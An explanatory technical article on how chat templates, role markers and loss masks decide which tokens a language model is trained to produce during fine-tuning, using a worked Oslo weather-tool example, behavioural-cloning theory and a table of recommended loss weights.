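# Loss masking and role markers: how fine-tuning decides which words are a language model's own actions

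## What are chat templates, role markers and loss masks?

A large language model reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or special markers) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. In a chat, the user's questions, the assistant's answers and the output of any software tools the assistant calls are all in one sequence, and the model has no separate input for each speaker. A chat template inserts markers into this sequence to show who is speaking, and during training a loss mask selects the tokens that the model learns to produce.

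### Next-token prediction and its loss

Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For language models that number is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the vertical bar means "given", and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, training changes the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, which makes the tokens that occurred more probable.

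Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, and every token is a target. A web page on which one person asks a question and another answers it trains the model to write the question as much as the answer. The resulting base model continues text and may or may not reply to it. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example conversations. SFT also uses next-token prediction with the same loss function, but the data change, and the set of tokens that count toward the loss usually does too.

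### One conversation, one string

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in Oslo. The assistant calls a weather tool, the tool returns "4 degrees, rain", and the assistant passes this on to the user.

Chat software stores the exchange as a list of four messages, each with a role, which says whom the message is from, and a content. The message with the role "user" holds the question. Next comes a message with the role "assistant", which holds a structured request in place of an answer: the name of a tool, get_weather, and an argument, Oslo. A message with the role "tool" holds the text "4 degrees, rain". The last message has the role "assistant" again and holds the answer. Hugging Face's *Tool use* guide builds the same pattern around the temperature in Paris. (Hugging Face is the company behind Transformers, a software library that many developers use to train and run language models.)

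The Oslo exchange lacks one common role, "system". A system message normally comes at the start of a conversation and contains the developer's instructions or background facts, such as today's date. The user typically does not see it.

A model can read only a sequence of tokens, so a chat template converts the list of messages into that form. The template is a fixed format, usually a few lines of code that come with the model. It puts a role marker before each message and an end-of-turn token after it. The table below shows the Oslo conversation formatted by a typical template, with the markers described in words.

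| Stretch of the string, in order | Who supplies it in use |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens a user message | Template |
| What is the weather in Oslo? | User |
| End-of-turn token | Template |
| Marker that opens an assistant message | Template |
| get_weather, Oslo | Model |
| End-of-turn token | Model |
| Marker that opens a tool message | Template |
| 4 degrees, rain | Weather tool |
| End-of-turn token | Template |
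| Marker that opens an assistant message | Template |
| It is 4 degrees and raining in Oslo. | Model |
| End-of-turn token | Model |

The model receives the twelve stretches as one continuous sequence of tokens. This template uses the same end-of-turn token all four times, but the model produces it only at the end of its own messages.

Chat templates differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model. Mistral's template puts markers before and after each user message and nothing before the assistant's text, while Zephyr's puts a role marker before every message. According to the guide, these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The markers are arbitrary symbols whose meaning a model learns only in training.

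Some templates divide the conversation differently. OpenAI's harmony format, for its gpt-oss models, has five roles: the four above plus "developer", which carries what most other formats put in the system message. Harmony also sorts the assistant's messages into channels, which separate private reasoning from the answer the user sees. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* names the assistant's role "model" and gives the tool's result no turn of its own. The application inserts the result into the model's turn, between two special tokens reserved for tool responses. In that format, the "4 degrees, rain" in the Oslo string would fall inside the model's turn, so a program could not separate the model's words from the tool's by the turn markers alone.

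### How a reply starts and stops

When the user has asked about Oslo and the assistant has yet to reply, the application renders the conversation so far and adds one more piece at the end, the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then continues the string, and since the string now breaks off at the start of an assistant message, the likely continuation is an assistant message. If the application leaves the marker out, as Hugging Face warns, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it. (For models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose template has no opening marker for the assistant, there is nothing to add.)

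A model keeps producing tokens until it produces one that the surrounding software treats as a signal to end the run. In many formats, this is the end-of-turn token. Harmony has three closing tokens. One ends an ordinary message, after which the model may begin another, for instance when it moves from reasoning to answering. The other two end the run, one after a finished answer and the other after a request for a tool.

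In the Oslo conversation, the model runs twice. The first run ends with the tool call. The model cannot execute the call itself, so the application queries the weather service, appends "4 degrees, rain" to the conversation, renders everything again and starts the second run, which ends with the answer. The model needs to produce a stop signal after its call, because otherwise it would keep predicting text and would probably write a made-up weather report.

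### The loss mask

To make a training example out of the Oslo conversation, a developer renders the finished exchange, answers included, and gives every token a weight $w_t$. The list of weights is the loss mask. The training loss is the weighted sum of the token losses divided by the sum of the weights:

$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The usual mask gives a weight of 1 to the tool call, the final answer and the end-of-turn token that closes each of them, and a weight of 0 to the user's question and "4 degrees, rain". Training on the end-of-turn token teaches the model when to stop, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes. Role markers and some other borderline tokens can be given either weight.

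Papers often write this loss in terms of a prompt (everything before the answer) and a response (the answer). Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the conventional loss as a sum over only the response tokens, divided by their number, which is the formula above with weights of 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, study the weight on the prompt, called the prompt loss weight. A weight of 0 masks the prompt completely, a weight of 1 gives the unmasked loss of pretraining, and fractions lie in between.

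Most training code keeps a second copy of the token sequence, called the labels, which holds the right answer for each position, and drops a position by overwriting its label with −100 instead of storing a weight. The convention comes from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* documentation, the loss function skips every target equal to ignore_index, which is −100 by default. Token numbers start at 0, so −100 never matches a real token. A skipped position adds nothing to the loss or its gradient (which determines how training changes each parameter), and the average covers only the remaining positions. This is equivalent to setting $w_t = 0$ in both the numerator and denominator. The same label removes padding, the filler tokens that bring the sequences in a batch to equal length.

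The labels can only mark a token as kept or dropped, so a developer who wants a prompt loss weight of 0.1 has to get each token's loss from the library and apply the weights manually. Because each position predicts the next token, many libraries shift the labels by one place internally. Sebastian Raschka points out that a developer who shifts them again can lose the first token of the response. If every label in an example is −100, the weights sum to zero and the average may be undefined.

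Using a chat template does not guarantee the right loss mask. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, if a dataset is stored as prompts and completions, the company's supervised fine-tuning program computes the loss only on the completions by default. If the dataset is stored as plain message lists, the developer has to turn on a setting to limit the loss to the assistant's messages, and the setting needs a template that marks where the assistant's text begins and ends. Otherwise the labels are a full copy of the input, and the model trains on the user's words too. Two people could fine-tune the same model on the same conversations with the same template and train it on different tokens because their files had different layouts.

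### A calculation with invented numbers

The Oslo question and the tool call that follows it show how the mask affects the loss. The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, each word counts as one token, the tool call has only three tokens, and the example omits the markers around the user's message.

| Token | Writer | Probability (invented) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | User | 0.10 | 2.30 |
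| is | User | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| the | User | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| weather | User | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | User | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Oslo | User | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| ? | User | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| get_weather | Model | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Oslo | Model | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| End-of-turn token | Model | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The seven user tokens have a total loss of 12.94, and the three assistant tokens have a total loss of 0.67. Without a mask, the average loss is 13.61 divided by 10, or 1.36. With the user's message masked, it is 0.67 divided by 3, or 0.22. The model's predictions are the same in both cases.

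Without masking, the user's message supplies 70% of the tokens but 95% of the total loss, because the model can't foresee which city the user will ask about. Training therefore mostly pushes the model to predict the question better. The imbalance grows with longer prompts. In Sebastian Raschka's example with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, the prompt supplies about 95% of the terms in the loss, even before accounting for how hard each token is to predict. Only experiments can show whether learning to predict prompts is useful or wasted effort.

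The model would write this exact tool call after this question with probability 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.51. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the masked total of 0.67 is minus the logarithm of that probability. The unmasked total is minus the logarithm of the probability of the question and the call together. With the prompt masked, training raises the probability of the reply given the request, rather than the probability of the whole exchange.

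Fractional weights make published loss figures hard to compare, because implementations normalize the weighted sum differently. With a prompt loss weight of 0.1, the weighted sum is 1.29 plus 0.67, or 1.96. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 3.7, gives 0.53. Chatterjee and colleagues divide by the number of tokens with nonzero weight, here 10, and would get 0.20, which is lower than the loss with the prompt fully masked. The *Cross-Entropy* documentation for Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, describes a sum with no division. The divisor changes the scale of the whole loss, and so may change the size of the step a given learning rate produces, but it doesn't change how much the user's tokens count relative to the assistant's within a batch.

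### The model still reads a masked token

The word "mask" suggests that the model cannot see the masked text. It can. The loss mask removes a token from the list of things the model has to predict and leaves it in the input. (An attention mask, a different device, does control which earlier tokens the model can draw on.)

In the table, "Oslo" has a probability of 0.01 in the user's message but 0.90 in the tool call, because by then the model has read the user's message, which names the city to look up. Masking that message doesn't change the 0.90, since the model computes it from the full text either way.

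Training also changes how the model processes the question, even when the question is masked. To predict "Oslo" in the tool call, the model uses internal representations that it computed while reading the user's words, and the gradient from the tool call flows back through those representations to the parameters that produced them. If the model had given "Bergen" a higher probability than "Oslo", the correction would change, among other things, how it reads a question about Oslo. A model trained with every user message masked therefore still learns a great deal about what those messages imply for its reply, but the loss doesn't directly reward it for being able to write them.

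## In what sense does a loss mask decide which words are the model's actions?

A language model predicts the next word in the same way whether the word is its own or someone else's. The loss mask limits training to correcting predictions of one speaker's words, so the model learns to imitate that speaker as an agent, with the other speakers as the agent's surroundings. But the mask doesn't control who writes the words once the model is in use, so the model can write another speaker's words, or someone else can write the agent's.

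### Splitting the probability of a conversation

Researchers who train agents describe an agent's interaction with the world as alternating observations and actions. In the Oslo conversation, the user's question is the first observation and the call to get_weather is the first action. The tool's "4 degrees, rain" is the second observation, and the model's reply to the user is the second action. Each of these takes several tokens. Action tokens are those the model writes when in use, including the end-of-turn tokens that close its messages. Observation tokens are those put into the context by other sources, such as the user, the tool or the template.

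The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole string as a product, in which each token contributes its probability given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the terms of a sum can go in any order, so the action tokens can stand together:

$$\log p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\sum_{t\in\mathcal A}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

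Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of positions that hold action tokens, $\mathcal O$ is the set that hold observation tokens, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$. The equation is exact, but it would be equally exact for any other division of the tokens, such as odd and even positions, so it is no reason to prefer this one.

To continue with the invented figures from the earlier calculation, suppose the model's loss, leaving out the role markers, is 12.94 on the user's question, 0.67 on the tool call, 4.70 on the weather report and 1.20 on the answer. The total is 19.51. The actions (the tool call and the answer) account for 1.87, and the usual mask removes the remaining 17.64, which comes from the observations (the question and the weather report).

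The remaining 1.87 corresponds to a probability of about 0.15. This is the probability that the model would write both of its messages if the user and the weather service supplied exactly the recorded words. It differs from the probability of the messages given everything else in the transcript, where the weather report would be evidence about the call that came before it. Here each action token is scored using only the text before it, which is all a model has when it is in use.

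A developer can also keep part of the second sum. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, apply the weighted loss given earlier to transcripts of an agent at work, with a weight of 1 on action tokens and a weight of $\lambda$ on observation tokens. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the usual mask, and setting it to 1 trains on the tool output as fully as on the agent's messages. (They mask the opening description of the task in both cases, so their $\mathcal O$ contains only the environment's replies.)

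### Masked fine-tuning as imitation

Keeping only the action sum makes supervised fine-tuning a form of behavioural cloning, a method long used in robotics and self-driving cars. A developer records what an expert sees and does, such as a human driver's view through the windscreen and steering movements, and trains a network to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. From these recorded trajectories, without rewards, the network learns a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation.

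Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set this out for an agent that passes through states $s_1,\dots,s_H$ and takes an action $a_h$ in each. A policy $\pi$ and an environment with transition probabilities $P$ together give a trajectory the probability

$$P(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$$

The environment's factors do not contain $\pi$, so the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable is also the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. Training a steering network to imitate a driver needs no loss mask, because the network does not predict the next camera image. A language model, however, uses the same parameters $\theta$ to assign probabilities to both the tool call and the weather report, so both sums in the split depend on $\theta$. A developer who wants only the policy has to remove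 the environment's sum explicitly.

For language models, Foster and colleagues take the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. Under this mapping, behavioural cloning with a logarithmic loss is the same as next-token prediction. A conversation with tools has one more kind of step, in which the environment responds to the model's end-of-turn token by adding a block of text that the model did not choose.

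Under the same mapping, pretraining is also behavioural cloning. Every token after the starting context is an action, and the expert is whoever wrote the page. Unmasked fine-tuning on chats likewise trains the model to imitate the user, the weather service and the assistant in turn. The usual mask restricts the imitation to the assistant, while an inverted mask produces a simulator of the user. Recent systems use the usual mask. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) counts a prediction in the loss only when its target token belongs to an assistant response, and *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) uses user messages, observations and tool returns as context and never as targets.

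*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the rule that a developer should never train on tokens the model didn't write, and applies it to supervised fine-tuning too. The rule holds literally in reinforcement learning, because the model generated the transcripts. In supervised fine-tuning, the transcripts usually come entirely from someone else, the expert the model learns to imitate. For example, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions in which a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had played the agent. The action tokens in those sessions were the Qwen3 models' own only in the sense that they stood where those models would later write.

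### Earlier agents that read everything and predicted only some of it

Researchers put observations and actions into one sequence before tool-using chat assistants were common. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained Gato, a 1.2-billion-parameter network, on 604 tasks that included Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted images, joint positions, button presses and text into one flat sequence of tokens. Gato learned the games by behavioural cloning, through purely supervised training on records of play that came mostly from specialist agents.

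Gato's loss has the same form as the masked loss for chat. It gives a weight of 1 to every token "either from text or from the logged action of an agent" and 0 to the rest, including images and other non-textual observations. The rule covers text regardless of who wrote it, so, taken literally, it also includes a written instruction that a game gives the agent. The mask therefore sorts tokens partly by author and partly by type of data. Reed and colleagues describe predicting the masked observations as a possible direction for future work and do not argue that it would do harm.

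In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) represented each step as three entries: the reward still to come, the state and the action. They trained the network to predict only the action. They report that predicting states or rewards as well did not improve performance, but they give no figures and suggest studying the question further. This is early evidence that training a model to predict observations may help little, though it comes from small networks trained from scratch on games and simulated robots.

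Their comparison with plain behavioural cloning shows more clearly that a token can matter without being a target. The cloning baseline on Atari used the same network without the entries for future reward, which the loss never trains the network to predict. On Breakout, the network scored 267.5 with those entries and 138.9 without them, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Scores varied widely over three runs, though, and on Qbert the plain version scored slightly higher. Over nine simulated walking and running settings, the average was 74.7 with the reward entries and 46.4 for plain cloning.

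### The mask, the template and the runtime

The phrase "the assistant's tokens" can have more than one meaning. The mask determines which tokens training fits. The template determines where each speaker's text goes and which markers surround it. The runtime, the software that runs the model, determines who writes each stretch and when the model has to stop. These usually pick out the same tokens as the assistant's, but the Oslo conversation shows several ways they can differ.

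| Stretch of text | Fitted in training? | Whose turn holds it? | Who writes it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to get_weather, usual arrangement | Yes | Assistant | Model |
| "4 degrees, rain", tool output left unmasked | Yes | Tool | Weather service |
| "4 degrees, rain", template without a tool turn | Only if the mask goes by turns | Assistant | Weather service |
| Reasoning before the call, mask on the call only | No | Assistant | Model |
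| First words of the answer, supplied by the application | Yes | Assistant | Application |
| Invented weather report after a call that did not stop | No | Tool or assistant | Model |

Gemma 4's template has no tool turn, so tool results appear inside the model's turn. A mask that keeps everything between that turn's markers would train the model to write weather reports, although it will never have to generate one at runtime.

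*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) is a published counterpart to the row on reasoning. It divides an assistant turn into thinking and action, and applies the usual loss only to the action tokens, which are the end of the reasoning, the complete tool call and the end-of-turn token. For the thinking tokens, it penalizes drift between the probabilities of the model in training and those of a fixed reference model. The model writes its own thinking tokens in use, but the loss does not train it to copy the recorded ones. "Action" here therefore covers only the points at which the agent commits itself to something, not every token it writes.

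In the last row, the developer has masked the end-of-turn token, so the model isn't trained to stop after a call and may make up the weather report. Those invented words are action tokens because the model wrote them, even though they look like a tool's reply and the mask left every real tool reply out of the loss.

Gato avoids this problem because its runtime stops the sampling. The environment supplies an observation, and the network samples one token at a time until it reaches the number of tokens that the environment's specification sets for an action. The runtime then decodes the action, carries it out and appends the new observation. A chat model's messages have no fixed length, so the model has to learn where its own action ends.

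### The argument that the mask should not matter

The split suggests that masking ought to make no difference to how the assistant behaves. Suppose the conversations come from some true distribution $q$, which gives the real frequency of each next token after each history. For a loss that simply adds up over tokens, the expected value is a constant plus

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t\in\mathcal A}D(q_t\,\|\,p_{\theta,t})+\lambda\,\mathbb E\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}D(q_t\,\|\,p_{\theta,t})$$

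where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. If some setting of $\theta$ makes every divergence zero, that setting gives the lowest loss for every value of $\lambda$. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the best fit to the assistant's words is the same whether or not training also fits the user's.

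This conclusion has two limits. With $\lambda=0$, the loss does not constrain the predictions at observation positions, so two models could reply identically and forecast the weather tool's output quite differently. The argument also covers only histories in the data, so it does not apply once a model departs from the recorded conversations, whatever the mask.

Under these premises, the mask can affect predictions at action positions only through the parameters. If the network used separate parameters for the user's words and the assistant's, fitting the user's words could not improve or worsen the fit to the assistant's, even with very little data. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, runs every token through the same weights. Even so, a single $\theta$ might fit everything, so the mask makes a difference to the fit when capacity or data are also limited, or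 when the training procedure fails to find the best setting.

A toy example shows the effect of model capacity. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of user and assistant messages, and 40% of the user messages and 10% of the assistant messages begin with "Please". A model with one parameter is too small to tell the speakers apart. When nothing is masked, it fits the average and begins 25% of its replies with "Please". When the user messages are masked, it learns the correct 10%. A model with two parameters, one per speaker, learns the correct 10% for its replies with or without the mask.

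*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows why the premise about capacity matters. If the set of candidate models contains the true policy, the error of next-token prediction shrinks in proportion to the number of training sequences, and the bound does not grow with their length. Otherwise this guarantee fails, and the paper constructs cases in which the best candidate has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ but next-token prediction selects one whose error grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2$ times the sequence length, up to a ceiling. The theorems compare the fitted model with the best candidate, not one mask with another. They still weaken any appeal to "the best fit", because a model that cannot fit everything has to trade some errors against others, and $\lambda$ changes that trade-off.

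Sharing parameters can help when data is limited. Foster and colleagues bound how far a policy trained on a deterministic expert's recorded actions can fall short of that expert. Their bound is lower by roughly a factor of the number of steps when the policy uses the same parameters at every step than when each step has its own, because each recorded action then helps train the policy for every step. Sharing between speakers could help in a similar way, since a user's complaint about a wrong answer may teach the model what a right answer looks like. Foster and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, but it is a reason to run the experiment.

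Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the question for decades. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, compares two ways of fitting the same classifier: maximizing the joint probability of inputs and labels, or only the probability of labels given inputs. If the prompt is the input and the response is the label, these are the unmasked and masked losses that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) define for a language model in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, except that their unmasked loss leaves out the template's tokens. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) treat the choice between the two as a choice of prior, an assumption about the parameters made before seeing the data. At one extreme, the same parameters explain the inputs and the labels, and at the other, the two sets of parameters are unrelated. Masking the user's words is then like assuming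 that how people ask questions carries no information about how to answer them.

Which assumption works better depends on the amount of data. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, note that label-only training usually gives more accurate classifiers when labelled examples are plentiful, but that joint training can do better when they are scarce. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, found that a balance between the two performed best when labelled data were limited, which would correspond to a prompt loss weight between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues similarly explain the gains they report from unmasked prompts as less overfitting to small datasets. The older results may not carry over to language models, because those classifiers did not start from a network already trained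 to predict all the text in a very large corpus.

Two objectives that share a best solution can also have nearly unrelated gradients during training. Zhang and colleagues computed separate gradients from action tokens and observation tokens at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. In the pretrained model, the two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Within the first 10 to 20 of 781 steps, the similarity fell to the level of noise. A small step along one of two perpendicular gradients leaves the other loss about unchanged. This fits their finding that the two kinds of training gave similar benchmark scores right after supervised fine-tuning. The scores diverged only after a later stage of reinforcement learning, which started from different parameters in the two cases. The argument about best fits doesn't apply to that stage.

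Even when their gradients are perpendicular, the two objectives are not fully independent, because common optimizers scale each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Those gradients come from every fitted token, so unmasking observations can change the steps that train the actions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) warns that overfitting noisy observation tokens can use up optimization capacity, and replaces the usual loss on them with a gentler one. The user's choice of Oslo is noise of this kind, and more training on such questions would not make it predictable.

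### When a model takes its own words as evidence

A model can fit an expert's recorded actions perfectly and still behave badly, because the expert chose the actions in the data but the model chooses its own in use. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, without knowing the location in advance, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. These predictions are correct for the expert. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

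Let $z$ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. An onlooker who watches the expert should update on both $a$ and $o$. An agent that chose $a$ without knowing $z$ should learn only from $o$:

$$P(z\mid a,o)\propto P(z)\,P(a\mid z)\,P(o\mid z,a)\qquad\qquad P(z\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(z)\,P(o\mid z,a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an intervention, an action that the agent imposed without the knowledge that normally guides it. The factor $P(a\mid z)$, the evidence contained in the expert's choice, then drops out. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines and a noisy expert who favours the best one. The agent stuck with a wrong machine in two of the three twenty-round runs that treated past actions as evidence, and it settled on the best machine in all three runs that treated them as interventions.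 Six runs are too few to do more than illustrate the difference.

A tool-using assistant could make the same error. Suppose a user asks for the weather "here", and the assistant was trained on transcripts of human operators who could see each user's location on another screen, so their tool calls always named the right city. The model can't see the location, so it guesses Oslo. Because the city in the call was always right in training, the model then treats its guess as correct and reports Oslo's weather to someone in Bergen without expressing doubt.

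The usual loss mask does not remove this problem. It deletes the observation sum, but the action sum still trains the model to predict each of the operator's actions from the operator's earlier ones and whatever those reveal. The assistant's role marker doesn't separate the two cases either, because it comes before the operator's words in training and the model's own words in use. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the action loss may be enough to learn a good policy and that adding an observation loss might help. But their remedy needs an expert to supply the ideal action while the model is acting, and they write that recorded demonstrations alone cannot provide this in general.

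This problem arises only when a fact that guided the expert is missing from the context. When the user names the city, as in the original Oslo question, the operator and the model have the same information, and reading an action as evidence gives the same result as reading it as an intervention. Long contexts often contain most of what the expert knew, which limits the problem. A developer can reduce it further by choosing transcripts whose author had only the information the model will have.

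### Where the comparison with cloning is weak

The trainer decides which words in a conversation are the model's actions. In a car, the camera supplies observations and the steering wheel carries out actions, so no one has to decide which is which. In a conversation, both sides use the same vocabulary. The word "Oslo" is an observation token in the user's question and an action token in the tool call. A role field in the developer's data file distinguishes the two uses, and the template turns that field into markers while the training code turns it into a mask. The same transcript can be used to clone the assistant, the user or both, and nothing in the text makes one of these the right reading.

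The developer also decides how much of the chosen speaker's text counts as action. *PACT* (2026) supervises what it calls model-controllable components, the reasoning and the tool calls, and keeps tool observations as context. It then gradually shortens the stretch of reasoning the model is trained to imitate and lowers the weight on the calls, because the expert's exact choice may be one of several valid ones. The same problem arises when a model is trained to imitate a driver's recorded steering angles, but in a chat the developer can set the strength of imitation separately for each span.

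A masked model produces the same kind of output at every position, a probability for each possible next token, so masking does not give it a separate policy in the way that a steering network is one. *ECHO* (2026) uses this to compute two losses from a single pass through the network, with one mask for a reinforcement-learning loss at the action positions and another for a prediction loss at the observation positions. A pretrained model can already predict both the agent's text and the environment's. Masked fine-tuning leaves its ability to predict the environment in place but does not maintain it. Zhang and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on actions only, their model predicted terminal output less well than the base model.

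## Which tokens in a conversation should carry loss?

Most loss weights in a conversation are easy to choose, with 0 for the user's question and 1 for the assistant's answer. The choice is harder for tokens that the template or the application inserts into an assistant message, and for tokens that the model will write in use but whose recorded version is a poor example to copy. A useful starting rule is to train on a token only if the model will have to write it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives similar advice for agents that use tools.

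### The borderline tokens

The role marker that opens an assistant message usually gets a loss weight of 0, because the application adds it before each reply and the model doesn't have to produce it. Raschka would train on the marker only if the model has to write it, which can happen in OpenAI's harmony format when a model moves from reasoning to answering. An answer in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, calls either choice defensible, because loss on the marker teaches the model to write a complete assistant turn. The choice probably makes little difference, since the marker is the same every time and the model soon predicts it almost perfectly.

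The end-of-turn token gets a weight of 1 wherever it closes one of the model's own messages, including a tool call. Many templates add a line break after it, but generation has already stopped by then, so the weight of the line break hardly matters.

The RLHF Book describes two common choices for conversations with several assistant replies, training on every reply or only on the last. Training on every reply gets more out of the data if every reply is worth copying. Training on just the last reply suits conversations whose earlier turns only provide context, for instance because a researcher invented them.

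A model predicts each token from the text before it, so in principle one example with loss on two replies contains the same token losses as two examples with loss on one reply each. This holds only if the template renders a reply the same way whatever comes after it, and templates for reasoning models often delete old reasoning to save space. According to its *Chat Template Description*, the fine-tuning toolkit XTuner removes the reasoning from every gpt-oss reply except the last, and by default only the last reply carries loss. If the earlier replies carried loss too, they would train the model to answer without reasoning.

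A developer who wants to train on every reply can instead make a separate example for each, which practitioners call unrolling. According to Fireworks' *thinking history* guide, the company's fine-tuning service does this for GLM 5.1, with one example per user turn, so that each reply appears in the context the model would see in use. Unrolling takes more computation: for a conversation with ten turns of 500 tokens each, a single example has 5,000 tokens, while the ten unrolled examples have 27,500 in total. According to Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension*, the context at each step must begin with the entire previous context and reply, unchanged, to avoid this extra computation.

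Reasoning text usually gets a weight of 1, because the model will write its own reasoning in use. A developer may still mask it, as in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, if the transcripts come from another model whose way of thinking the developer doesn't want to copy. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that Qwen3's template drops old reasoning but keeps reasoning through a chain of tool calls, so that the model's current plan stays visible. The cutoff is the last real user query, and Fireworks describes the same one for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8. The Oslo exchange therefore keeps the reasoning before the tool call and the reasoning before the answer, which matter equally, and both can carry loss.

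Tool calls get a loss weight of 1 and tool results get 0. Verma argues that a model trained on tool results learns to invent them, such as page contents and confirmation screens, instead of calling the tool and reading the reply. The training loss still falls smoothly, so the problem doesn't show up there. Some developers, such as Zhang and colleagues, deliberately train on tool results anyway.

An application can also write the first words of the assistant's reply, such as "It is", and let the model continue. These prefilled words get a weight of 0 if the application will always supply them, and a weight of 1 if the model will sometimes have to write them itself. A file of prompts and completions can mark where the prefilled words end. In Hugging Face's example, the prompt ends with "The sky is" and the completion is " blue." A list of messages has no field for a boundary inside a message,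 so the developer has to prepare the tokens and labels, which Hugging Face's library then uses unchanged.

A useful training record can include a mistake that the assistant later corrects. Suppose the assistant requests the weather in Bergen, notices the error, requests it for Oslo and then answers correctly. If every assistant token has a loss weight of 1, the model also learns to make the wrong request. If the developer discards the record, the model gets no demonstration from it of how to recover. The developer can instead keep the wrong call and its result in the context with a weight of 0, and train on everything the assistant does afterwards.

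The nearest evidence comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Verma builds each pair from two actions that an agent took on the same web page, one that an automatic checker passed and one that it failed. He argues that a failed run is usually mostly correct, and cites other work for the estimate that blaming every step in it lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. Supervised fine-tuning with zero weight on a bad step is less effective, since it doesn't teach the model to take that step but doesn't discourage it either. It also needs a person or a checker to find the bad step.

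The table applies these choices to the Oslo exchange, with some reasoning, a mistaken call, a prefilled opening and earlier turns added.

| Stretch of the string | Usual weight | When to choose otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| User's question and its markers | 0 | The developer also wants the model to predict requests |
| Marker that opens an assistant message | 0 | The model opens some messages itself |
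| Reasoning before the call | 1 | The developer doesn't want to change how the model reasons |
| get_weather, Bergen (mistaken) | 0 | No one has checked the steps, so the mistake goes unnoticed |
| get_weather, Oslo | 1 | Other calls would have done as well, so a lower weight may suit |
| End-of-turn token after a call or answer | 1 | No good reason |
| 4 degrees, rain, with its markers | 0 | The developer wants the model to predict its tools |
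| "It is", from the application | 0 | The model will have to open this way unaided |
| "4 degrees and raining in Oslo." | 1 | No good reason |
| Earlier reply, exactly as the model would write it | 1 | The reply only sets the scene |
| Earlier reply, without its reasoning | 0 | The model should also learn to reply without reasoning |

### How training code finds the assistant's text

Once the developer has chosen the loss weights, the training code has to find the tokens they apply to. Older code searched for the marker that opens the assistant's text. Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer* guide, for version 0.9.3 of its TRL library, recommends DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM. This class takes the marker as text, converts it into tokens, finds those tokens in the conversation and keeps the loss on what follows.

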